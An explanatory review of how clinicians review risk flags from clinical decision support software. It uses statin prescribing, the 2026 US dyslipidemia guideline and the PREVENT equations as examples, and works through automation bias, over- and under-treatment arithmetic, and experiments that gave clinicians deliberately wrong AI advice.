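# Human review of risk flags in clinical decision support: automation bias, over- and under-treatment, and evidence from trials

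## What a risk flag is and what its reviewer does

Clinical decision support is software that applies a rule or a statistical model to a patient's medical record to give a clinician information or advice about that patient. Hospitals and general practices use it to warn of drug interactions, prompt vaccinations and estimate the chance of future illness. Much of this software raises flags, which are messages that a patient's computed risk, or a decision a clinician has proposed, meets a preset rule and needs a clinician's attention. In review, the clinician checks the flag before deciding whether to treat the patient.

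Statins, tablets that lower cholesterol, are a convenient running example because guidelines base their use on a calculated risk. A doctor offers them to someone who has never had a heart attack or stroke when the estimated risk of having one within ten years passes a threshold, the level of predicted risk above which software raises a flag or a guideline advises treatment. Software calculates the risk and a clinician signs the prescription, but how much the clinician adds is an open question.

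### From record to prescription

In a 2017 trial at the University of Pennsylvania's health system, Patel, Kurtzman and colleagues gave family doctors a dashboard of patients who met the American guideline for a statin but had no statin prescription on record (*Effect of an Automated Patient Dashboard Using Active Choice and Peer Comparison*, 2018). A typical patient was a man of about 62 with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of about 13.6%.

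Software has to find the man's data before he can appear on such a list. *Risk prediction models for macrovascular complications in type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a review from October 2026, describes record systems that retrieve the values automatically, compute the risk and attach a treatment recommendation. The American score uses his age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes status and smoking status. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* (2026) lists many more inputs for QRISK3, the British counterpart, including a deprivation score for the patient's area, family history, kidney disease, migraine, rheumatoid arthritis and severe mental illness.

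When a patient's record lacks an input, software can either compute no score or fill in the missing value. Viswanadham, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant statin initiation in primary care*, excluded every patient who lacked an input from the previous three years, and described this as consistent with how the health system's own record calculates risk. A patient with no recent cholesterol test would presumably get no score there, and so no flag. QRISK3 fills in missing values. According to *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* (2025), it estimates a missing blood pressure or cholesterol ratio from age and sex, and assumes that a patient with no smoking record is a non-smoker and that one with no diabetes entry doesn't have diabetes. These guesses are reasonable for most people,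 but they lead to an underestimate of risk for a smoker whose doctor never recorded the habit.

The same risk score can also be calculated differently. Merlo and Rubaiyyat (2025), in *Comparison of Cardiovascular Risk Estimation and Statin Prescribing in Primary Care*, compared Framingham risk scores stored in one Canadian clinic's records with the same scores from an online calculator, and found an average difference of 3.44 percentage points. Only 40 patients had a stored score and the confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 6.76 points, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but any gap is odd for what is nominally one score. Practices may also use an older formula than their guideline recommends. In the UK, the 2023 guideline recommended QRISK3 while clinical systems still had QRISK2 built in (*Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*, 2024).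 Calculators can also be faulty, as happened with the one in the British record system SystmOne.

The threshold in the Pennsylvania trial was 7.5%, so the man with 13.6% would go on the list. His doctor could click one button to select a standard dose of atorvastatin for every patient listed, or go through the patients one at a time and choose that dose, another dose, another statin, or no prescription. A doctor who chose not to prescribe had to pick a reason from a menu, such as that the patient was ineligible, the patient had declined, or the risks outweighed the benefits, but needed no reason to prescribe to everyone. A study coordinator then prepared the order and the doctor signed it.

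Other flags interrupt the doctor's work. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied one that appeared when a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease (CKD) and high blood pressure. It came with a drug order already ticked, and to continue, the doctor had to accept it, defer it to the next visit, or override it and give a reason. An override is a reviewer's decision not to follow a flag, whether the flag was right or wrong. The flag appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it 14.6% of the time. Their most common reason for overriding was that they would measure the blood pressure again. Some also typed comments, which show that doctors override for very different reasons. One disputed the diagnosis ("Does not have CKD"), another accepted it but rejected the drug because it had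 once caused this patient a dangerous swelling ("Angioedema to ACE!"), and another objected to the timing ("Never met him yet. This field is too early").

Orders that doctors accepted in the alert still needed a signature, and doctors signed only about a third of the accepted orders to start the usual drug. Yet doctors who saw the flag placed and signed a recommended order, in the alert or elsewhere, for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not see it. Samal and colleagues could compare flagged patients with and without the message because the second group had silent flags, which the software computes and records but does not show.

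Clinicians can also ignore a flag if its design allows it. *Electronic Health Record Alerts to Improve Lipid Lowering* (2026) distinguishes passive alerts, which a clinician can dismiss without doing anything, from active alerts, which require an action or a reason.

Many patients don't complete this process, or never enter it. In the American health system that Viswanadham and colleagues studied, 9,271 of 20,373 eligible patients started a statin in 2024. The study counted orders, and some of the other patients may have refused a statin, so not every missing order was a failure of care. In the UK, only around a third of people who began statins in 2015 and 2016 had a QRISK score on record, according to *Cardiovascular risk estimation and statin adherence* (2025), so most had no recorded score to justify the prescription.

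### What the reviewer can see

The Pennsylvania dashboard displayed a fair amount of information next to each patient's name: the risk score, cholesterol and other blood fats, body mass index, smoking history, known heart disease and liver tests, along with a link to the guideline. Patel and colleagues do not list any figure for how often the score is wrong for patients like these.

A missing code is harder to display, because a record with no diabetes entry looks the same whether the patient tested negative or was never tested. The missing information may be elsewhere in the record, where the software does not read it. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) notes that the inputs for risk scores are often in free-text notes. The software may also read the wrong field. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning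 Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital alert about suicidal patients that responded to any depression on the long-term problem list, whatever the reason for the current admission.

The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US, recommends in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) that software or its labelling identify the inputs, point out missing or unexpected values and describe the results of validation studies. The guidance is non-binding, and it is unclear how many products follow it.

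Suppose the doctor sees "13.6%" and the main inputs. She can ask the man whether he smokes and take his blood pressure again, but she cannot tell from the screen whether the score overestimates risk for men like him. That depends on its calibration, which is how closely predicted risk matches the share of such patients who go on to have the event. If the score is well calibrated, about 136 of every 1,000 untreated men with his score will have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years. The doctor cannot check this from one patient, because he either has the event or does not. Researchers have to sort a large group by predicted risk, usually into tenths, and compare the predicted risk in each tenth with the share of patients who had the event.

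A score can also rank patients poorly. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a sepsis model in daily hospital use that reached 0.63 when outsiders tested it.

### Right flags, wrong flags and missing flags

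A flag is right if a correct risk estimate and a full review would have led to an offer of treatment. It can therefore be wrong because the risk estimate is wrong, or because the treatment does not suit the patient even though the estimate is correct. This standard is more useful than judging a flag by whether the patient goes on to have a heart attack. Judged that way, about 86% of flags on men with a true risk of 13.6% would be wrong, and no clinician could have known which.

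| Software | Clinician | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right flag | Accepts | The patient gets an offer he should have |
| Right flag | Overrides | Under-treatment, unless someone corrects it later |
| Wrong flag | Accepts | Commission error, leading to over-treatment |
| Wrong flag | Overrides | Review has caught the mistake |
| No flag, though one was due | Does not act | Omission error, leading to under-treatment |

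Reviewing flags cannot fix the problem in the last row. A clinician who works through a list of flags can remove patients but has no occasion to add any. Even perfect review therefore does nothing for the smoker whose record wrongly lists him as a non-smoker, and somebody has to notice him without a prompt.

A commission error is acting on a wrong flag or recommendation, and an omission error is failing to act because the software raised no flag. Both can arise from automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024) quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The older definition covers omission errors better,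 because a clinician who relies on the software to flag problems has stopped looking for them.

Automation bias is a tendency, so a single error does not prove it. A doctor who prescribes a needless statin after a wrong flag might have prescribed it anyway. Evidence of the bias needs a comparison with clinicians who had no software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) is an early experiment that made this comparison, and its participants missed more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software. Effort also appears to matter. In an experiment with 2,784 people on a non-medical labelling task, described by Bengio and colleagues, participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when the correction took extra work. The Pennsylvania dashboard had a similar imbalance, since clinicians could choose treatment for everyone with a single button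 but had to give reasons for refusing. But according to FDA guidance, automation bias grows when a decision is urgent, and statin prescribing ought to be a fairly easy case for review because a statin can wait a week.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect, with clinicians paying less attention to flags as the number of flags grows. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) says that fatigued clinicians override more flags and read each message less deeply. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how a run of false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the true ones, and cites override rates above 90% for drug alerts. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against reading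 overrides as fatigue or unsafe care, since an override may reflect a duplicate message or a known exception. A high override rate is also consistent with good review if most flags are wrong.

Over-treatment means treating someone who would not have been offered treatment after a correct risk estimate and a full review. Under-treatment means not treating someone who would have been offered it, but this excludes patients who hear the case for a treatment, such as a statin, and decline.

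A full review's conclusion can be judged against the guideline or against the patient's own net benefit, meaning the good the treatment does him minus its harms and burdens, and the two standards can give different answers. At 13.6%, the man is above the guideline's threshold, so he should be offered a statin. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in risk from statins at about 30%, which would take him from 13.6% to roughly 9.5%, or four fewer events among 100 such men over ten years. In return, he would have to take a daily tablet and might have side effects. If he also has a cancer likely to kill him within two years, he is still above the threshold but has almost nothing to gain. The guideline is easier to apply to thousands of records, which is probably why researchers favour it, but the result depends on which risk score they use. Of the 50 patients Merlo and Rubaiyyat examined, 23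 would have dropped into a lower risk category under the American score instead of Framingham.

### The software behind the flag

The simplest flags come from fixed rules. One example in the FDA guidance is a message about low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin, a heart drug. The blood-pressure alert in kidney disease is also a rule, with more conditions. A clinician can retrace a rule to see which condition triggered it.

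Statistical risk scores such as QRISK3 are equations whose weights researchers estimated from the histories of large groups of patients. They output a probability, and somebody has to choose a threshold to turn it into a flag. Machine-learning models also learn from past patients, so the boundary between them and risk scores is blurry, but they usually use far more inputs and include interactions that nobody specified in advance. For example, Viswanadham and colleagues built a model with about 645 inputs to predict whether a visit would end in a new statin prescription. It was a research tool and raised no flags, but a reviewer who might check a dozen inputs against the patient in front of her could not check all 645.

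A language model can flag problems in a plan the clinician has already written but not yet carried out, for instance that a patient with diabetes and high cholesterol is leaving without a statin. It can draw on free-text notes that a risk score doesn't use, and it can give reasons in sentences. But the reasons may be fluent and wrong, and there may be no published equation or fixed threshold to check them against.

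### Why the kind of study matters

Testing the software alone is not enough, as an example from Sánchez shows. In a trial with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, doctors with access to the model scored 76% on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Studies of flags and their reviewers differ in what they can measure. Researchers can use modelling to calculate how many people a given threshold and error rate would send for treatment, but they have to assume how clinicians behave. In experiments with deliberately wrong advice, they can count commission and omission errors because they know the right answer, though usually no real patient is involved. Hospital records contain real overrides but mostly don't show whether each flag was right. Trials can measure process outcomes, which are what clinicians did, such as prescriptions written, or patient outcomes,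 such as heart attacks and deaths. Many trials are cluster-randomised, which means they assign whole groups, such as all of a clinician's or hospital's patients, because a doctor who sees flags for some patients may start to treat the others differently. Even a good trial of visible against silent flags tests the flag and its review together, so researchers have to vary the review to find out what it contributes.

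## Calculating over- and under-treatment: thresholds, flags and review

Setting a risk threshold for statins means deciding how many people should take a daily tablet so that one of them avoids a heart attack or stroke. A patient's expected benefit is their risk without treatment multiplied by the fraction of events the drug prevents (the relative reduction). If a statin prevents a quarter of events, it lowers a ten-year risk of 10% to 7.5%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. Doctors then have to treat 40 such people for ten years to prevent one event (1 divided by 0.025), so the number needed to treat is 40. Of those 40, 36 would have stayed well without the tablet, three have a heart attack or stroke despite taking it, and one avoids an event because of it. The number needed to treat rises to 80 at a risk of 5% and about 133 at 3%. England lowered its threshold from 20% to 10% in 2014, which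 doubled the number needed to treat at the threshold from 20 to 40.

The harms of a statin don't shrink along with the benefit, so below some level of risk they outweigh it. In the current American guideline, *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues (2026) estimate that level by comparing prevented events with new cases of diabetes, the most common serious harm attributed to statins. They assume that a moderate dose prevents 35% of events, so doctors have to treat about 95 people at a risk of 3% to prevent one. The statin also causes about one case of diabetes for every 95 people with prediabetes who take it for ten years. Prevented events and new cases of diabetes are therefore equal in number at a risk of about 3%. For a high dose, which prevents more events but causes more diabetes, they are equal at about 7%.

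The 3% figure depends on several choices. If a moderate dose prevented only a quarter of events, the figure would rise to 4.2%. Counting a heart attack as worse than a diagnosis of diabetes would lower it below 3%, and the guideline acknowledges that the two are not equally severe. Counting the nuisance of a daily tablet would raise it again. The figure also depends on the patient, because people with normal blood sugar rarely develop diabetes on a statin.

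### A new score and new thresholds

As well as changing the threshold, the 2026 guideline replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations, the American risk score used in the Pennsylvania dashboard, with the PREVENT equations. Researchers had fitted the old score to about 25,000 people, some of them born before 1930. They fitted PREVENT to recent data on about 3.3 million US adults and tested it on another 3.3 million. PREVENT leaves out race, adds kidney function and covers ages 30 to 79. According to Blumenthal and colleagues, it ranks patients about as well as the old score did but is much better calibrated, and its estimates are generally 40 to 50% lower for the same patient.

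The man with an estimated risk of 13.6% would get an estimate of roughly 7 to 8% from PREVENT, even though nothing about him has changed. If a statin prevents a quarter of events, the number needed to treat for men like him rises from 29 to between 49 and 59.

The change varies across patients. The American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* (2026) describes a study by Peng and colleagues in which 22% of adults aged 40 to 79 changed risk category, with 14% moving down and 7% moving up. Men, Black adults and smokers were the most likely to move down, while women and people with diabetes were the most likely to move up.

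The guideline lowered the thresholds to match the lower estimates. The table lists the old and new categories, with the advice as summarised in Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

| Category | Old score | PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5% | Under 3% | Healthier habits; a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 |
| Borderline | 5% to under 7.5% | 3% to under 5% | Consider a statin after discussing it and looking at other risk factors |
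| Intermediate | 7.5% to under 20% | 5% to under 10% | Start a statin |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-dose statin |

The guideline also grades its advice by strength. For statins, Class 1 advice, which is a firm recommendation, begins at a ten-year risk of 5%. Class 2 advice, which is weaker and describes treatment as reasonable or worth considering, begins at 3%. Class 2 also covers people aged 30 to 59 with a ten-year risk below 3% if their 30-year risk is at least 10% or their LDL cholesterol is between 160 and 189 mg/dL.

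The old and new categories match only roughly. A patient with an old score of 7.5% would typically score between 3.8% and 4.5% on PREVENT, which is below 5%. To reach 5%, a typical patient needs an old score between 8.3% and 10%. The class 1 threshold is therefore stricter in practice, although the number is lower.

One reason given for choosing 3% is that it keeps the number of candidates for treatment steady. Among 70 million adults whose treatment depends on the score, about 26 million had an old score of at least 5%, and about 25 million have a PREVENT score of at least 3%. A steady total avoids upheaval in clinics, but it can't show whether the right people are in the group.

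### How many people the guideline moves

In *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) applied the old and new rules to 24,199 participants in NHANES, a national survey that measures people's blood pressure and cholesterol. The sample represents 180.2 million adults aged 30 to 79. Under the new rules, 3.0 million fewer adults were taking a statin or were recommended one at the class 1 threshold. The new score alone would have reduced the total by 10.4 million, but lowering the threshold from 7.5% to 5% added back 7.4 million. At the class 2 threshold, the total rose from 86.2 million to 107.0 million, mostly because of the 30-year rule.

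So the same guideline shrinks the group that doctors should firmly advise to take a statin and greatly enlarges the group for whom a statin is reasonable. A hospital that sets its flags at class 1 and another that sets them at class 2 would both be following the guideline. Diao and colleagues note that health systems have not settled on either threshold.

The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* reports a larger increase, of "nearly 25 million more" adults, from a study by Sayed, Peterson and Navar in the journal JACC. That study counted everyone eligible for statin consideration, including 16 million people aged 30 to 59 who have a low ten-year risk but a 30-year risk of at least 10%, so this increase should be compared with the 20.8 million. Both studies found the same main cause.

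The remaining gap of about four million people more likely comes from different survey years and different readings of the old guideline than from the JACC study's exclusions. The survey years ended in 2020 for the JACC study and in 2023 for Diao and colleagues. Diao and colleagues' class 2 comparison treats everyone with an old score of 5% or more as already eligible, and a narrower reading would leave more people to become newly eligible. The JACC study left out people who already had cardiovascular disease or took cholesterol-lowering drugs, and eligibility among the rest rose from 26% to 41%. Leaving them out makes the percentages larger but doesn't explain the gap. Diao and colleagues counted everyone on a statin as eligible under both guidelines, so those people don't add to their increase either.

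Three other counts help show how much the count depends on the population studied. The University of Michigan's *More than half of U.S. adults now qualify for statins* describes a study by Anderson and colleagues of adults without cardiovascular disease. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller part of NHANES. *New 2026 Hyperlipidemia Guideline Expand Treatment Eligibility from 41% to 55%* (Bartelt, Higgs and colleagues, 2026) used the medical records of patients without cardiovascular disease who had a recent visit and cholesterol test.

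| Study | Population | Change in eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues, class 1 | 180.2 million | 3.0 million fewer (down 1.6 points) |
| Diao and colleagues, class 2 | 180.2 million | 20.8 million more (up 11.6 points) |
| JACC study, from the American College of Cardiology | Adults without cardiovascular disease or cholesterol-lowering drugs | Nearly 25 million more (up 15 points) |
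| Anderson's study, from the University of Michigan | 154.5 million | 21.5 million more (up about 14 points) |
| Spitz and colleagues | 77.8 million | 11.2 million more (up 14.5 points) |
| Bartelt and colleagues | 21.4 million | 2.9 million more (up 13.3 points) |

Apart from the class 1 row, the percentages agree much better than the counts, but some of that agreement is probably luck. Bartelt and colleagues did not apply the 30-year rule, and many of their newly eligible patients were in their seventies.

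If a statin prevents a quarter of events, the number needed to treat is 40 at a 10% risk, whether that risk is over 30 years or ten. But under the 30-year rule, each of those 40 people takes the tablet for 30 years, so preventing one event takes 1,200 person-years of treatment, compared with 400 at a ten-year risk of 10%. At a ten-year risk of 3%, it takes about 1,330. The 30-year rule therefore requires about as much treatment per event prevented as the 3% threshold does.

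Supporters of early treatment would probably find this too pessimistic, because they expect decades of lower cholesterol to prevent more than a quarter of events. Sayed, Peterson and Navar point to evidence that cumulative lifetime exposure reflects risk better than one measurement at an older age. But Anderson, who helped write the guideline, acknowledges that no randomised trial has followed low-risk people for 30 years, and he calls treatment in this range a "preference-based decision".

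The people who lose a recommendation differ from those who gain one. At the class 1 threshold, Diao and colleagues found that 3.5 million fewer men and 0.6 million more women would be taking a statin or recommended one. The share of Black adults taking or recommended a statin fell by 4.3 percentage points, more than double the overall fall. The old score used race as an input and gave Black adults a higher starting risk. If PREVENT is better calibrated in every demographic group, as the guideline's writers report, many of those patients had inflated estimates and now have more accurate ones. Diao and colleagues still urge vigilance, because Black adults die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates than white adults and are less likely to receive a statin when guidelines call for one.

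A new guideline also changes which flags are right, so any measured rate of over- or under-treatment depends on the guideline used. Before the guideline came out on 13 March 2026, it was normally correct to leave a 45-year-old woman with a ten-year risk of 2% and a 30-year risk of 12% without a statin. Since then, she has counted as under-treated without one if a full discussion would lead her doctor to offer it.

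### What a reviewer does to the totals

This example uses invented round numbers, keeps the score and threshold fixed, and adds clinicians who review the flags. The software raises 1,000 flags, of which 700 are right and 300 are wrong, and fails to flag another 200 patients who need treatment. If the clinicians accept every flag and don't check unflagged patients, 300 people are over-treated and 200 are under-treated.

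Suppose instead that a careful reviewer accepts 90% of the right flags and 50% of the wrong ones, and finds 10% of the patients the software missed. Over-treatment falls by 150 patients, to 150. Under-treatment rises by 50, to 250, because she rejects 70 right flags and doesn't find 180 of the 200 patients the software missed.

The same calculation works for any numbers. Let R be the right flags, W the wrong flags and M the missed patients. Let a be the share of right flags the reviewer accepts, b the share of wrong flags she accepts, and c the share of missed patients she finds. Then:

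- over-treated = b × W
- under-treated = (1 − a) × R + (1 − c) × M

Without review, there are W needless treatments and M missed ones. Review therefore prevents (1 − b) × W needless treatments and adds (1 − a) × R − c × M missed ones. If the second quantity is zero or less, review reduces over-treatment without adding to under-treatment. In the example, the reviewer would have to find at least 35% of the missed patients to make up for the 70 she wrongly turned away.

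Otherwise the verdict depends on how bad a missed treatment is compared with a needless one. Review does more good than harm if a missed treatment counts for less than this many needless ones:

(1 − b) × W ÷ [(1 − a) × R − c × M]

For the careful reviewer, this ratio is 150 ÷ 50, or three. If a missed treatment is more than three times as bad as a needless one, accepting every flag would be better for the patients as a group.

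A reviewer with strong automation bias might accept 98% of right flags and 90% of wrong ones, and find none of the missed patients. She leaves 270 people over-treated and 214 under-treated, and her break-even is 30 ÷ 14, or about 2.1. (Experiments with deliberately wrong advice have measured real acceptance rates.)

| | Over-treated | Under-treated | All errors | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
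| Accept every flag | 300 | 200 | 500 | 0 |
| Careful reviewer | 150 | 250 | 400 | 240 |
| Biased reviewer | 270 | 214 | 484 | 44 |

The biased reviewer is never the best of the three. The careful reviewer does better when a missed treatment counts for less than three needless ones, and accepting every flag does better when a missed treatment counts for more.

A hospital that audited only overrides would conclude that the two reviewers were equally good. The careful reviewer overrides 220 flags and is right about 150 of them, while the biased reviewer overrides 44 and is right about 30, so 68% of each reviewer's overrides are correct. But the careful reviewer also accepts 150 wrong flags and the biased reviewer accepts 270, and an audit has to sample accepted flags to find them.

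### How much a missed treatment counts

The guideline's comparison of heart attacks with diabetes allows a rough estimate of this weight. On its assumptions, 1,000 people with prediabetes who take a moderate dose for ten years have about 10.5 extra cases of diabetes. If 1,000 such people with a ten-year risk of 10% go untreated, they have 35 heart attacks and strokes that a statin would have prevented but avoid the 10.5 cases of diabetes, a net loss of 24.5. If 1,000 people with a true risk of 1% take the statin because of wrong flags, they avoid 3.5 heart attacks and strokes but get 10.5 cases of diabetes, a net loss of 7. On these figures, a missed treatment is 3.5 times as bad as a needless one, and the careful reviewer does slightly more harm than good.

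If the missed patients have a risk of 5% instead of 10%, their net loss is also 7, so the two mistakes are equally bad and careful review is clearly worthwhile. The harm from overriding a correct flag therefore depends heavily on the patient's risk. Overriding one does little harm if the patient is just above the threshold, but if the patient is at high risk, it can cancel out the benefit of stopping several needless prescriptions.

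This calculation treats a heart attack and a diagnosis of diabetes as equally bad. If a heart attack or stroke is twice as bad, the weights rise from 3.5 and 1 to 17 and 7, and the careful reviewer fails in both cases. But the calculation also leaves out every other drawback of a statin, such as side effects and the price and inconvenience of the tablets, and including them would lower the weights. No formula can settle the weight, and patients with the same risk may reasonably disagree about it.

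### Moving the threshold or reviewing the flags

A change of guideline can alter more decisions than a reviewer does. In Bartelt and colleagues' records, the new guideline adds about 338 patients and removes 14 for every 1,000 who were eligible under the old one, a total of 352 changes. The careful reviewer changes 240 decisions per 1,000 flags, and the biased reviewer changes 44. Changing only the score and keeping the threshold at 7.5% would have removed 10.4 million of the 77.5 million adults in Diao and colleagues' class 1 count, or about 134 per 1,000.

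Not everyone who is eligible for a statin takes one. Under the older guidelines, about half of the Americans who could have benefited from a statin were not receiving one, according to an editorial cited by the University of Michigan. If only half of the 338 newly eligible patients started a statin, the guideline would change fewer decisions than the careful reviewer, but still far more than the biased one. Some real reviewers intervene much more often than either of these, such as the doctors studied by Samal and colleagues, who overrode about 60% of their flags, or 600 per 1,000. The comparison holds best for a reviewer who accepts nearly everything, for whom the choice of score and threshold largely determines the outcome.

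The threshold and the review also affect each other. Suppose a hospital lowers its threshold and gets 300 more flags, of which 100 are for patients it used to miss and 200 are wrong. There are now 800 right flags, 500 wrong ones and 100 missed patients. With the careful reviewer, 250 people are over-treated and 170 under-treated, both fewer than when clinicians accepted every flag at the old threshold. With the biased reviewer, 450 are over-treated and 116 under-treated. So a low threshold can work well if reviewers reject wrong flags, but a hospital that expects careful review and doesn't get it will treat many people needlessly. This assumes that the careful reviewer stays as careful with 1,300 flags as with 1,000, which alert fatigue makes doubtful.

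The 2026 guideline takes a similar approach. In the borderline range from 3% to 5%, it recommends that doctors calculate the risk, personalise it with facts the score leaves out, and use a heart scan to reclassify the patient if the decision is still uncertain, rather than simply prescribe. Good review matters most for these borderline flags, but it also offers each patient the least benefit for the doctor's time.

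### What the reviewer has to know

A reviewer who overrides flags at random makes things worse under most weightings of over- and under-treatment. If she accepts 80% of right and wrong flags alike and finds none of the patients the software missed, she prevents 60 needless treatments but leaves 140 more patients without treatment they need. To do better, she needs information that separates right flags from wrong ones and that the software lacks or gets wrong.

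The guideline lists signs of higher risk that PREVENT leaves out, including a parent or sibling with early heart disease, South Asian or Filipino ancestry, lupus, rheumatoid arthritis, early menopause and pre-eclampsia in a past pregnancy. Another is a high level of lipoprotein(a), an inherited blood fat that the guideline recommends measuring at least once in every adult. A very high level is associated with at least double the risk, so a patient with a PREVENT estimate of 2.5% might have a risk of 5% or more, but software that flags patients only at estimates of 3% or above would miss this patient.

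These factors can add patients but mostly cannot remove them. Blumenthal and colleagues warn that having none of the factors does not mean a patient's risk is lower than PREVENT calculates, so a doctor should not override a flag for that reason alone. They also caution that a factor can be linked to heart disease without improving PREVENT's prediction, and that nobody has yet shown an improvement for most of the listed factors.

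The reviewer also has to know which factors the score already includes. Rheumatoid arthritis adds information to a PREVENT estimate, which doesn't account for it. QRISK3 already includes it, so a British doctor who raised a QRISK3 estimate because of a patient's arthritis would be counting the disease twice.

Rejecting wrong flags takes different information. A repeat blood pressure reading or a question about smoking can expose a bad input. A scan for calcium in the heart's arteries can also help. If the scan finds none and the patient would rather avoid a statin, it is reasonable under the guideline to wait three to seven years and scan again, except in patients with certain other risks such as smoking or diabetes. A doctor may also know that the patient is frail or has a serious illness that makes a benefit in ten years unlikely. Such knowledge matters more now that the American score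 extends to age 79. Diao and colleagues estimate that 2.1 million adults aged 76 to 79 gained a statin recommendation at the class 1 threshold, although a meta-analysis of 28 trials found a weaker benefit in people over 75.

### When the software and the reviewer make the same mistake

A clinician is likely to miss many of the same patients as the software, because she reads the same record and may be prone to automation bias, so the two are probably not independent checks. In the example, the software misses 200 of the 900 patients who need treatment, or 22%. If the clinician examined everyone separately and also missed 22%, both would miss about 44 patients if their mistakes were unrelated, and all 200 if she missed the same ones.

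Wrong flags can also come from mistakes that the reviewer would make herself. Suppose 200 of the 300 wrong flags come from errors a reviewer can see, such as an implausible blood pressure, and she rejects three quarters of them. The other 100 come from errors that she makes too, and she accepts them all. She accepts 50 + 100 = 150 wrong flags, as many as the careful reviewer, but her 50% acceptance rate is a weighted average of 25% for the first group and 100% for the second.

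This affects which software errors are worth fixing. If developers remove 100 of the visible errors, wrong flags fall from 300 to 200, but over-treatment falls only from 150 to 125, because the reviewer was already catching most of those errors. If they remove the 100 shared errors instead, over-treatment falls from 150 to 50. A test of the software alone would show the same improvement in both cases.

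The old American score is a real example of a shared error. It overestimated risk for many adults, and their doctors had no better figure to compare it with. Checking the inputs would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the equation.

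## Experiments in which clinicians were given wrong advice

The example used invented rates, with the careful reviewer accepting 50% of wrong flags and the biased reviewer 90%. To measure the real rate, researchers need cases with a known answer, so they describe fictional patients or use archived scans and slides with a settled diagnosis. They attach advice to each case, make some of it wrong on purpose, and count how often clinicians follow the wrong advice.

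The count also needs a comparison, so some researchers collect each clinician's own answer before showing the advice, some give another group no advice, and some give another group only right advice. None of the experiments described here involved statins or any other preventive drug. In most of them, clinicians made a diagnosis, often from an image, so the results show how clinicians respond to a computer's suggestion in general, not how they review risk flags.

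### How far accuracy falls

Goddard and colleagues reviewed the early experiments in 2012. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong advice overturned initially correct judgements at a rate of 6 to 11%.

In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

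The higher figure in each pair comes from readings with correct advice, not from readings without advice, so these falls of 60 and 37 points partly reflect how much the correct advice helped.

The Swedish study *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 GPs, trainees and medical students on 21 photographs of eardrums. The participants diagnosed each photograph alone and then again with probabilities from an AI system that the researchers had made up. The AI's favoured diagnosis was wrong for three photographs. Wrong advice lowered accuracy on those three from 41% to 25%, while right advice raised accuracy on the other 18 from 67% to 83%. Of the 58-point gap in accuracy with advice, 16 points came from the harm of wrong advice, 16 came from the help of right advice, and 26 were already there without advice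 because the three photographs were harder.

Qazi and colleagues' trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared two groups of doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Assessors who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored both reasoning and diagnoses. The average score was 73.3% for doctors given planted errors and 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

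That average covers all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three with planted errors, the average loss on those was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the errors was probably larger. The course didn't fully protect doctors from the errors. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

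### Why published rates differ so much

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%. In their experiment, 28 people who work in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an estimate from a real AI system. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%. In 38 of 560 readings (7%), participants who had been right on their own gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. But the 560 include all the readings in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

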